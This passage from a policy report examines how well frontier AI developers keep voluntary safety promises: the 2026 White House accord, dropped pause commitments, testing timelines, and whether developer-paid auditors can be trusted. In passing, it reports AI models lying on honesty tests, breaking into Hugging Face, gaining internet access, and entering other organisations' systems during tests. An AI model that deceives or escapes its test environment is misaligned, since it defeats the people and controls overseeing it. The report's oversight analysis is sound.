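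xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replied that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with a coding agent, which acts on its own. xAI's later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just inside the limit. The exact number made the breach easy to spot, but it had no visible effect on the release, and a limit that lets a model lie in 49 cases out of 100 was not demanding in the first place.

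### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, less than three months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes its four commitments. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

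1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
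4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, signed the accord. Microsoft and Amazon did not, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others agreed to the text, according to The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). No Chinese or European developer signed.

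*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had started thinking about the pledge at a state dinner the week before. He discussed it with Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch. Zuckerberg was the main author, with help from Huang and administration officials, and Meta was one of the companies the pledge was meant to restrain.

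The accord carries no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

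Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, fit the company making them, and let the public check them. The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by requiring someone other than the people running the controls to check them. It does less well on the three recommendations. Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same promises as OpenAI. The auditors report to the company's own board, and none of the four commitments requires anyone to publish the auditors' findings. The accord also set no dates at first.

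The dates came from a task force that Trump announced on 4 October. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, its members include the vice president and the defense secretary, and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Later that month, it told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported. On 3 December, it agreed on a timetable with the six companies, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

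| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

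As of early December 2026, none of these deadlines has arrived, so no company has met or missed one yet. The last is less firm than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting by that date.

A company could meet the December deadlines just by reassigning a few employees, signing a contract with an auditor and publishing a plan. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The controls are supposed to monitor models in "critical areas", but the companies and the task force had not fully defined these areas, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026). Until they do, a company could choose areas in which its models already behave well.

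The timetable may still give the accord a little force, because a company that falsely announced that it had hired an auditor could face a deception case like those described earlier. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal law against deceptive business practices, helps lead the task force. But such a case would not punish a weak audit, and a company could avoid the risk by announcing very little.

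### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

The six signatories of the accord made their promises together, so none of them should lose much ground to the other five by keeping them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was harder to keep because it bound only Anthropic. Under its "if-then" rules, if a model reached a certain ability, Anthropic would put certain safeguards in place or pause until it could.

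Under its policy, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protection against misuse and theft because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had loosened the rule for that protection, no longer requiring its security to stop certain insiders with access to the systems that handle the model weights.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, removed the central commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its own safety thresholds. Anthropic instead promised regular risk reports, outside review of some of them, and a public list of nonbinding safety goals. According to *TIME*, it also said it would delay development if its leaders believed both that Anthropic was leading the AI race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant. This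 promise would not require a delay if Anthropic were level with its rivals, however dangerous its model was.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, explained the change by saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). A model that crossed certain thresholds would have forced Anthropic into a commercially devastating slowdown while its competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

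A strict safety promise can lead a company to test its models less honestly. Suppose a model scores 58 on a test with a threshold of 60, and the testers think another week of work might raise the score by a few points. A manager will probably approve the extra week if reaching 60 means writing a longer report, but may well decide that 58 is accurate if it means stopping training for six months. A company that relaxes its promise might therefore learn more about its models.

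It would also have less reason to act on what it learned. Anthropic's promise to pause was valuable to outsiders because it was supposed to hold even when pausing hurt the company, but Anthropic dropped it to avoid that harm. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had signed and which contained no exception for a company whose rivals don't pause.

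The researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted this in July 2024. They argued that the investors and computing suppliers behind billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate safety promises that reduced their returns, so companies would drop such promises once they became inconvenient. Gallagher thinks Karnofsky's account supports their argument, and concludes that the policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic.

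Anthropic faced other pressures too. In the same month, the Pentagon was threatening it over its limits on military use, but that dispute concerned different promises, which Anthropic kept. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their published frameworks, had taken effect in January. Fear of its penalties is not a very good explanation, because Anthropic had already prepared by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework just before the law took effect. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. Competition, the reason people at Anthropic gave, fits the timing better.

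A law can also leave a promise weaker than it looks. Anthropic's detailed policy is voluntary, while the document California can enforce is vague. Gallagher expects that an auditor checking the enforceable document would probably find that Anthropic had complied, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Some companies keep the strict rule but add an exception for competition. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its *Preparedness Framework* that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Under Google's framework,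 the company's adoption of its safety measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

The argument for such clauses is reasonable. If a rival already offers a model that will explain how to grow a dangerous virus, an attacker will use that one, so a filter on OpenAI's model would prevent little harm and would lose OpenAI some customers to the rival.

Every developer can use the same argument. If ten companies have clauses like these, the most careless one can give each of the other nine an excuse to relax its own safeguards. Each company judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, so none has to wait for proof of harm. OpenAI's conditions make this less likely, mainly because it would have to announce the change and explain it to customers and regulators, an embarrassment that a developer avoids if it can decide privately that its rivals are no better.

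The exception also works in only one direction, since neither OpenAI's clause nor Google's promises to stop if the company's main rivals stop. Such a promise would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of pausing. The racing models described earlier help explain why companies are reluctant to pause first, but not why so few have published the terms on which they would pause if their rivals did.

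### Narrow readings, missing cards and missing computers

A company can escape a promise by reinterpreting it, without changing the text. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 as its first model rated High for cybersecurity ability. As Gallagher reads the *Preparedness Framework*, this rating required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard, but said the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. On that reading, the safeguards depended on an ability that OpenAI said it had no robust way to evaluate. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, both concluded that the original wording was clear.

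System cards have often been late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its card about six weeks later. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, saying the model was not at the frontier. Customers deciding whether to adopt a model on its first day can't use a card published three weeks later, and by then the journalists who might have questioned the results may be covering other stories.

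Google's case in February 2026 was less clear. After an update, the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3 scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about them, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that that model's evaluations applied. Google later added that further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

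If that inference is right, the public used a new frontier model for seven days while only its predecessor's test results were available. Google may well have tested the new model properly, but outsiders couldn't check that or compare the results with Google's thresholds. SB 53 had been in force for about six weeks by then, but it requires a new report only for a new or substantially modified model. Whether it required one from Google depends on facts about Deep Think that only Google knows.

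Promises of money or computing power are even harder to check. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team doing this research, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. The promise contained an exact figure, but nobody outside the company could check whether OpenAI was keeping it. The computers the researchers wanted could also have trained or run products, so OpenAI had to keep choosing between this research and its customers' needs.

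### Less time to test

Testing periods have shortened as competition has grown. People who tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 had about six months. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given some testers of its o3 model less than a week. The one- to two-week periods listed earlier for other models fit the same pattern.

A shorter testing period does not always mean less testing. OpenAI said that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and a program can repeat in one night what took a team a month. But automation mostly speeds up existing tests. It does less for an expert who notices something odd on the fifth day and needs another two weeks to understand it. A developer that releases a model every two months also has less time to wait for that expert than one that releases a model every year.

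Hurry can also affect how safely a company runs its tests. On the day the six companies signed the accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. In company emails seen by the newspaper, executives called for faster testing, and the tests then went ahead without appropriate security checks, according to Duball's summary.

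If this account is accurate, OpenAI ran the tests, but too quickly to make sure that the models could not get out. A count of completed evaluations or a system card full of scores would still have made the company look diligent. Similarly, all six signatories that made promises to governments could honestly report by January that they had tested their models in every critical area, even if one of them had done so in a test environment that was still connected to the internet.

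### When companies did slow down

Developers have sometimes put safety ahead of commercial advantage. Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing and to avoid starting a race. No scandal, lawsuit or public campaign had pushed it to wait. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company in the world, while Anthropic did not release Claude until March 2023. This is perhaps the best evidence that a developer can restrain itself without outside pressure, but executives could also cite it as a reason not to delay a release.

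The delays of 2026 came under different conditions. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. The Hugging Face break-in had happened in July, fifteen state attorneys general had already told OpenAI to preserve its records, and early tests suggested that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking.

The test result is important because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development at that level, so its written policy may have contributed to the pause. But OpenAI had other strong reasons to pause, and it is difficult to say how much the policy added. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, about two days after a two-week pause would have ended, and only the company knows whether the pause delayed the release.

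The second pause was broader. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. If the paused work normally used $20 million of computing power a day, the eleven days would have cost at most $220 million, and less if OpenAI used the machines for other work. That is more than most safety tests cost, and OpenAI paused before anyone had reported serious harm from this incident.

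After July, another escape could have been disastrous for OpenAI, because the company would have struggled to convince a court that it had not foreseen it. Altman had also just supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. OpenAI signed the White House accord on the tenth day of the pause, and it would have been awkward to keep training while promising the president that its models would not enter other people's systems. Commercial, legal and political pressures all favored a pause this time, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if they conflicted.

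On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed *pretraining* of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and give Anthropic time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that make its models more capable to other work, including alignment.

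According to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve later ones. The wait is meant to leave time to find problems before they can affect the next model. It is shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggested the law should require before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. The difference gives a rough idea of how much longer Amodei thinks companies could wait if their rivals had to wait too.

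Anthropic was under pressure even without a specific incident. It had disclosed four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems during tests. On 10 November, it told investors that it had met its own threshold for dramatically accelerated AI progress, and two days later, nonprofits asked a court to stop it and four other companies from developing new models. Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September, and would have looked inconsistent if Anthropic had carried on at full speed. The announcement came in an essay arguing for legislation, and helped to make that case.

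Anthropic could afford the delay more easily than a month earlier. It had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market eleven days before the announcement, and its current models stayed on sale. The delay will cost it more later if a rival releases its next model first and takes customers from Claude. Outsiders can't verify that training would otherwise have begun in November, because Anthropic doesn't publish its training timetable. But they could check some other claims, for instance by asking an assessor with access to the company whether the 100 employees are still doing safety work in March.

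The delay came nine months after Anthropic removed its promise to pause. Anthropic chose how long to wait, and it had dropped the rule that might have kept it waiting if the safety work is still unfinished in January. Its defenders could still argue that the rule was unnecessary, since the company slowed down without it.

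## Can auditors chosen and paid by developers be relied on?

Most of the evidence of whether a developer has kept its safety promises is inside the company, and outsiders can see it only by invitation. Each of the six companies that signed the White House accord is due to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. How much the public learns from these audits will depend on who picks and pays the auditor and who can cut passages from the report.

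### The conflict of interest

An audit is supposed to serve the people who rely on it, such as investors or regulators, but the company being audited usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee. If the report is harsh, the company can hire a different auditor next year.

Suppose an audit firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the client for ten years. If an honest but harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 50 percentage points, it costs the firm about $5 million in expected profit. A lenient report might be exposed by an accident. If the chance of exposure is 5 percent and it would cost the firm $40 million in other business, the expected loss is only $2 million, so the firm makes more money by being lenient. If someone else rechecks the firm's work and the chance of exposure rises to 20 percent, the expected loss from leniency is $8 million,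 which is more than the firm would lose by reporting honestly.

Being chosen and paid by a developer can bias an auditor even without bribery. The auditor might give the company the benefit of the doubt when the evidence is unclear, or spend less time on the tests most likely to find a problem. The pressure to keep a client happy is probably worse in frontier AI than in accounting, because a large accounting firm has thousands of clients and can afford to lose one, but there are only a few frontier developers to audit.

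### An experiment with polluting factories

The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how auditors worked and measured the effects (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions during three visits a year and report to the state regulator.

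Under the system's safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its licence. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, when a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study. At that price, auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements.

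The study covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
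4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract suspicion than much lower ones. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

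The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary. If the readings for a pollutant averaged 300 units with a standard deviation of 100, that cut would lower the average to 279. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not separate the effects of each, and they warned that the results might not apply to other industries. AI differs in at least two ways. Engineers can measure a chimney's emissions with the same equipment, but two teams testing the same AI model may reach different conclusions, as OpenAI and Irregular did about GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. The factories also faced a regulator that could cut off their electricity, and an auditor that reports only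 to a developer's board has no such threat behind it.

Still, the experiment gives reason to worry about rules that let companies choose their own auditors. The Illinois bill's ban on tying the auditor's fee to the audit's outcome would stop the crudest kind of pressure, but a developer could replace an auditor it found too strict.

Credit ratings had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold securities built from mortgages chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later found that 83 percent of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Honest errors about house prices explain some of this, but research cited by Duflo and colleagues suggests that the agencies' financial interests mattered too. The research compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one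 paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

### Why use paid auditors at all?

Private auditors have some advantages. Few people know how to draw out everything a model can do, and most of them work for developers or a small number of private groups. A private firm can offer them higher salaries than most governments can, and can rewrite a test within days of a new model's release. Developers' fees also let auditing grow, because donors might pay for a few careful studies a year but probably not for continuous checks on every large developer.

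A paid auditor also has a reputation to lose, but that does not always prevent a bad audit. Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had a valuable reputation, yet it approved the accounts of the energy company Enron. Enron had paid it about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for work other than auditing. Andersen's work for Enron destroyed the firm in 2002, and large auditors have known since then how badly a bad audit can damage them.

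Concern for their reputation encourages auditors to be honest only if people who value honesty decide which auditors get hired. Duflo and colleagues point out that when factories choose their own auditors, an auditor can attract clients by becoming known for leniency. If an insurer or a large customer accepted reports only from auditors it trusted, a developer would have more reason to hire a strict one.

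The Gujarat results support private auditing in one respect, because the same firms did much better work under different terms. That is a reason to change how auditors are chosen and paid before giving up on private auditing.

### Assessors that refuse developers' money

Auditors can also avoid the conflict of interest by refusing payment from developers. Donors fund most of METR's work. It has never accepted money from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office. But it accepts large amounts of free model use from the companies it studies.

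Other assessors are funded differently. British taxpayers fund the AI Security Institute, while Irregular and Gray Swan are businesses that sell testing. OpenAI has said it offers outside testers payment or free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the results.

Even an assessor that takes no money needs the developer's permission to see unreleased models and internal records. If it publishes a harsh report, the developer may not invite it back. METR still criticised Anthropic in May 2026, saying that a section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). One objection was that the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic nonetheless gave METR much deeper access that August.

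### What METR could see and what it could publish

METR next assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, as the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and so learned far more than an outside tester can in the week before a release.

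METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own index of model ability suggested 1.9 times, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

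Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a notice that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and said it was removing material that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk. It also added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

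Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a report about faster AI research could give its rivals ideas for speeding up their own. But a company with the same rights could also remove evidence because it was embarrassing, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference. They also have to trust METR's judgement of the redacted evidence, much of which METR said had several plausible interpretations. Redactions mattered less in METR's earlier study of AI agents inside four developers. METR reported that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the study said otherwise.

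METR's access did show that Anthropic was less certain in private than in public about how much AI had sped up its research. In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate of a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic said there that the true figure might plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

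In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. The review may have contributed to that decision, although Anthropic had begun warning investors before the review came out.

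The arrangement depends on the developer's honesty. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its report both with and without redactions. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Interviews are also less useful if employees are afraid to speak. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom says that contact with METR was the issue.

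### Levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves. It has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Auditors at the higher levels see more and take less on trust:

| Level | What the auditor sees and relies on | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company; conclusions mainly about one system | The best current practice; recommended as a baseline for all frontier AI |
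| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements; risks across the company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level, the non-public information could include a model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company divides its computing power, minutes of safety decisions, and interviews with staff.

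Suppose a developer says that none of its models has escaped from a test environment this year. At the first level, an auditor might read the company's list of incidents and test the environment for a few days. At the second, it might also interview the engineers and compare the list with a sample of the original logs. To reach the fourth, it would have to establish that nobody had altered the logs or run a model on computers missing from the company's records. METR's work at Anthropic seems closer to the second level than the first, though it covered only one risk and METR did not issue a formal audit opinion.

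The scale could make a claim such as "independently audited" more informative. Customers would know that an AAL-1 audit can't rule out that the company hid information from the auditor. They would also be less likely to rely on outdated results, because Brundage and colleagues want each audit to state the conditions under which it remains valid. A major change to the model could then invalidate the audit's conclusions, even if the report was only two weeks old.

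To protect auditors' independence, they also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and work under standard terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor. They say the search for other ways to pay auditors is urgent. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, similar to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron collapsed.

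Brundage and colleagues do not rely on market demand alone to spread these audits. They list stronger incentives among the most urgent needs, and ask governments to include audit requirements in their purchasing rules and to settle what insurers may exclude. This fits the evidence that customers mostly ask about risks to themselves. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC, and would probably gain from more auditing. But they also know from experience how little a developer may let an outsider see.

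### Independent verification organisations

CSIS's remedies for the insurance market included government-licensed independent verification organisations, which would certify AI developers. In the usual version, the state sets the outcomes developers should achieve, such as a very low risk that their models help someone make a biological weapon. Licensed organisations then compete to work out how to measure those outcomes and to certify the developers that achieve them. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this "regulatory markets". Its supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do, and that fixed rules soon go out of date.

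According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Connecticut has gone furthest. A law it passed in spring 2026 creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five verification organisations. Certification will help a company defend itself in court but will not protect it completely. A California bill, SB 813, would have shielded certified developers from injury claims, but it failed. Hashim and colleagues explained that two of the three main frontier AI bills in Congress rely on verification organisations, while the third would put government evaluators inside the companies.

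A legal benefit gives developers a reason to seek certification even if their customers don't ask for it. It also means a bad certificate can do more harm. Suppose certification reduces the damages a developer expects to pay by $100 million. The developer would willingly pay $10 million for it, and would prefer a certifier that was sure to approve it. If the certifier is too lenient, accident victims could find it harder to win compensation than if nobody had checked the developer.

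AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers under these schemes. Competition between certifiers is meant to improve the tests but could just as easily make them more lenient. A state licence limits this only if the state can recognise a poor certifier and is willing to remove it. Gujarat had the power to remove its auditors, but 29 percent of audits still contained false reports.

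AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a developer has to pay for any resulting accident itself. If it has $500 million at stake, a lenient assessment could cost it far more than a certifier would lose by refunding a $10 million fee. The insurer could still hire outside testers, but their client would then be a company that wants to know about the danger.

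The proposal depends on insurers being able to judge frontier AI, and many are now trying to exclude it from coverage. Even the largest policies would pay only a tiny fraction of the losses from a catastrophe. An insurer that expected a disaster once in 100 years could collect premiums for decades without checking much, and then go bankrupt when the disaster came. Compulsory insurance therefore looks more promising for accidents that happen fairly often and cost less than the insurer can pay.

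### What should a private regulator be paid for?

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study a different solution, in which the government pays the private regulators. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good tests. The AI companies see this choice, then decide whether to develop their systems safely. A company that skips safety moves faster and may win the race if it isn't caught. In simulations with 50 regulators and 50 companies, both groups tend to copy the strategies that earn the most.

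Paying regulators a bounty for each violation they catch fails to sustain good testing, because good tests deter violations. If companies behave safely whenever they face a capable regulator, that regulator earns nothing, even though it has done its job. It can't recover the cost of its tests, so it stops investing in them, and the companies become careless again.

In a simplified version of the model, good tests cost a regulator 1 unit and the government pays 2 units. Companies are safe when the tests are good. When the tests are poor, companies are unsafe and never get caught.

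| How the government pays | Regulator's profit with good tests | Regulator's profit with poor tests |
|---|---|---|
| The same fee for everyone | 1 | 2 |
| Only for catching a violation | −1 | 0 |
| Always, unless the regulator misses a violation | 1 | 0 |

Good tests are more profitable than poor ones only in the last row, which Bova and colleagues call "vigilant incentives". The regulator earns a fee when companies are safe and loses the fee when it overlooks something. The Gujarat scheme was similar. Auditors received a fee whatever they found, but earned less if a second team's readings contradicted theirs.

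Someone has to discover the violations that regulators miss. In the example, if the government finds only 40 percent of them, a regulator with poor tests keeps its 2 units the other 60 percent of the time. It earns 1.2 units on average, more than it would earn with good tests. For good tests to earn more, the government has to find more than half of the missed violations. If it pays 10 units instead of 2, it only needs to find more than a tenth. But Bova and colleagues warn against large payments in most cases, because too much checking can slow companies down when the risks are low.

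They found that a regulatory market balanced these problems better than direct government regulation when nobody knew how dangerous the technology was. This result depends on the model's assumptions, including that the government can force every company to take part. The model also matches companies with regulators, so it doesn't account for developers looking for the most lenient one. A regulatory market would still need officials who understand AI well enough to notice what a private regulator has missed.

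### A standards body created by the developers

On 14 July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a US standards body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that the brokerage industry pays for and a federal agency supervises. The new body would get most of its money from the AI industry, and its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

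At first, developers would voluntarily share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release. Many outside testers now get about a week. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before a company could release it in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers couldn't train their models to pass them. It would also encourage outside auditors to help with the work.

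Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who endorsed the idea. Within three days of the essay, the White House was reportedly reviewing a similar plan, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations. But *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised President Trump against the idea.

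OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026) explained in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the three companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order had failed to win enough support inside the administration. They now hoped to launch the body without government oversight by early 2027. The body's enforcement powers were still unclear.

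That removes an important part of Hassabis's model. FINRA's members pay for it, but they can't abolish federal supervision. A body created by three developers would depend on them for money and cooperation. It might still be stricter than an auditor working for one company, because each developer would benefit from catching its rivals' mistakes. But all three would also benefit from keeping the standards affordable, and perhaps from making them hard for smaller competitors to meet.

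*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, gives further details of the planned body, which would support testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners disagreed about whether it should test models itself, since the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing. They did not expect the first assessments to cover Meta or many open-source developers. Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, though the planners had not yet approached everyone on their list.

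Accreditation could exclude incompetent auditors, but a developer could still choose the most lenient one on the approved list. The accrediting body could prevent this by collecting fees from all its members, assigning auditors at random and paying a second team to repeat some of the tests, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. The functions 李 describes include none of these steps.

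## How well has self-regulation worked in other industries?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body, and many other industries have created bodies to police themselves. Chemical companies, nuclear operators, makers of electrical goods and stockbrokers have all tried something similar, with very different results. Researchers know most about the chemical industry's programme, which apparently did nothing to reduce pollution.

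### Chemicals: Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. Canadian companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1985. The main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made participation a condition of membership in October 1989.

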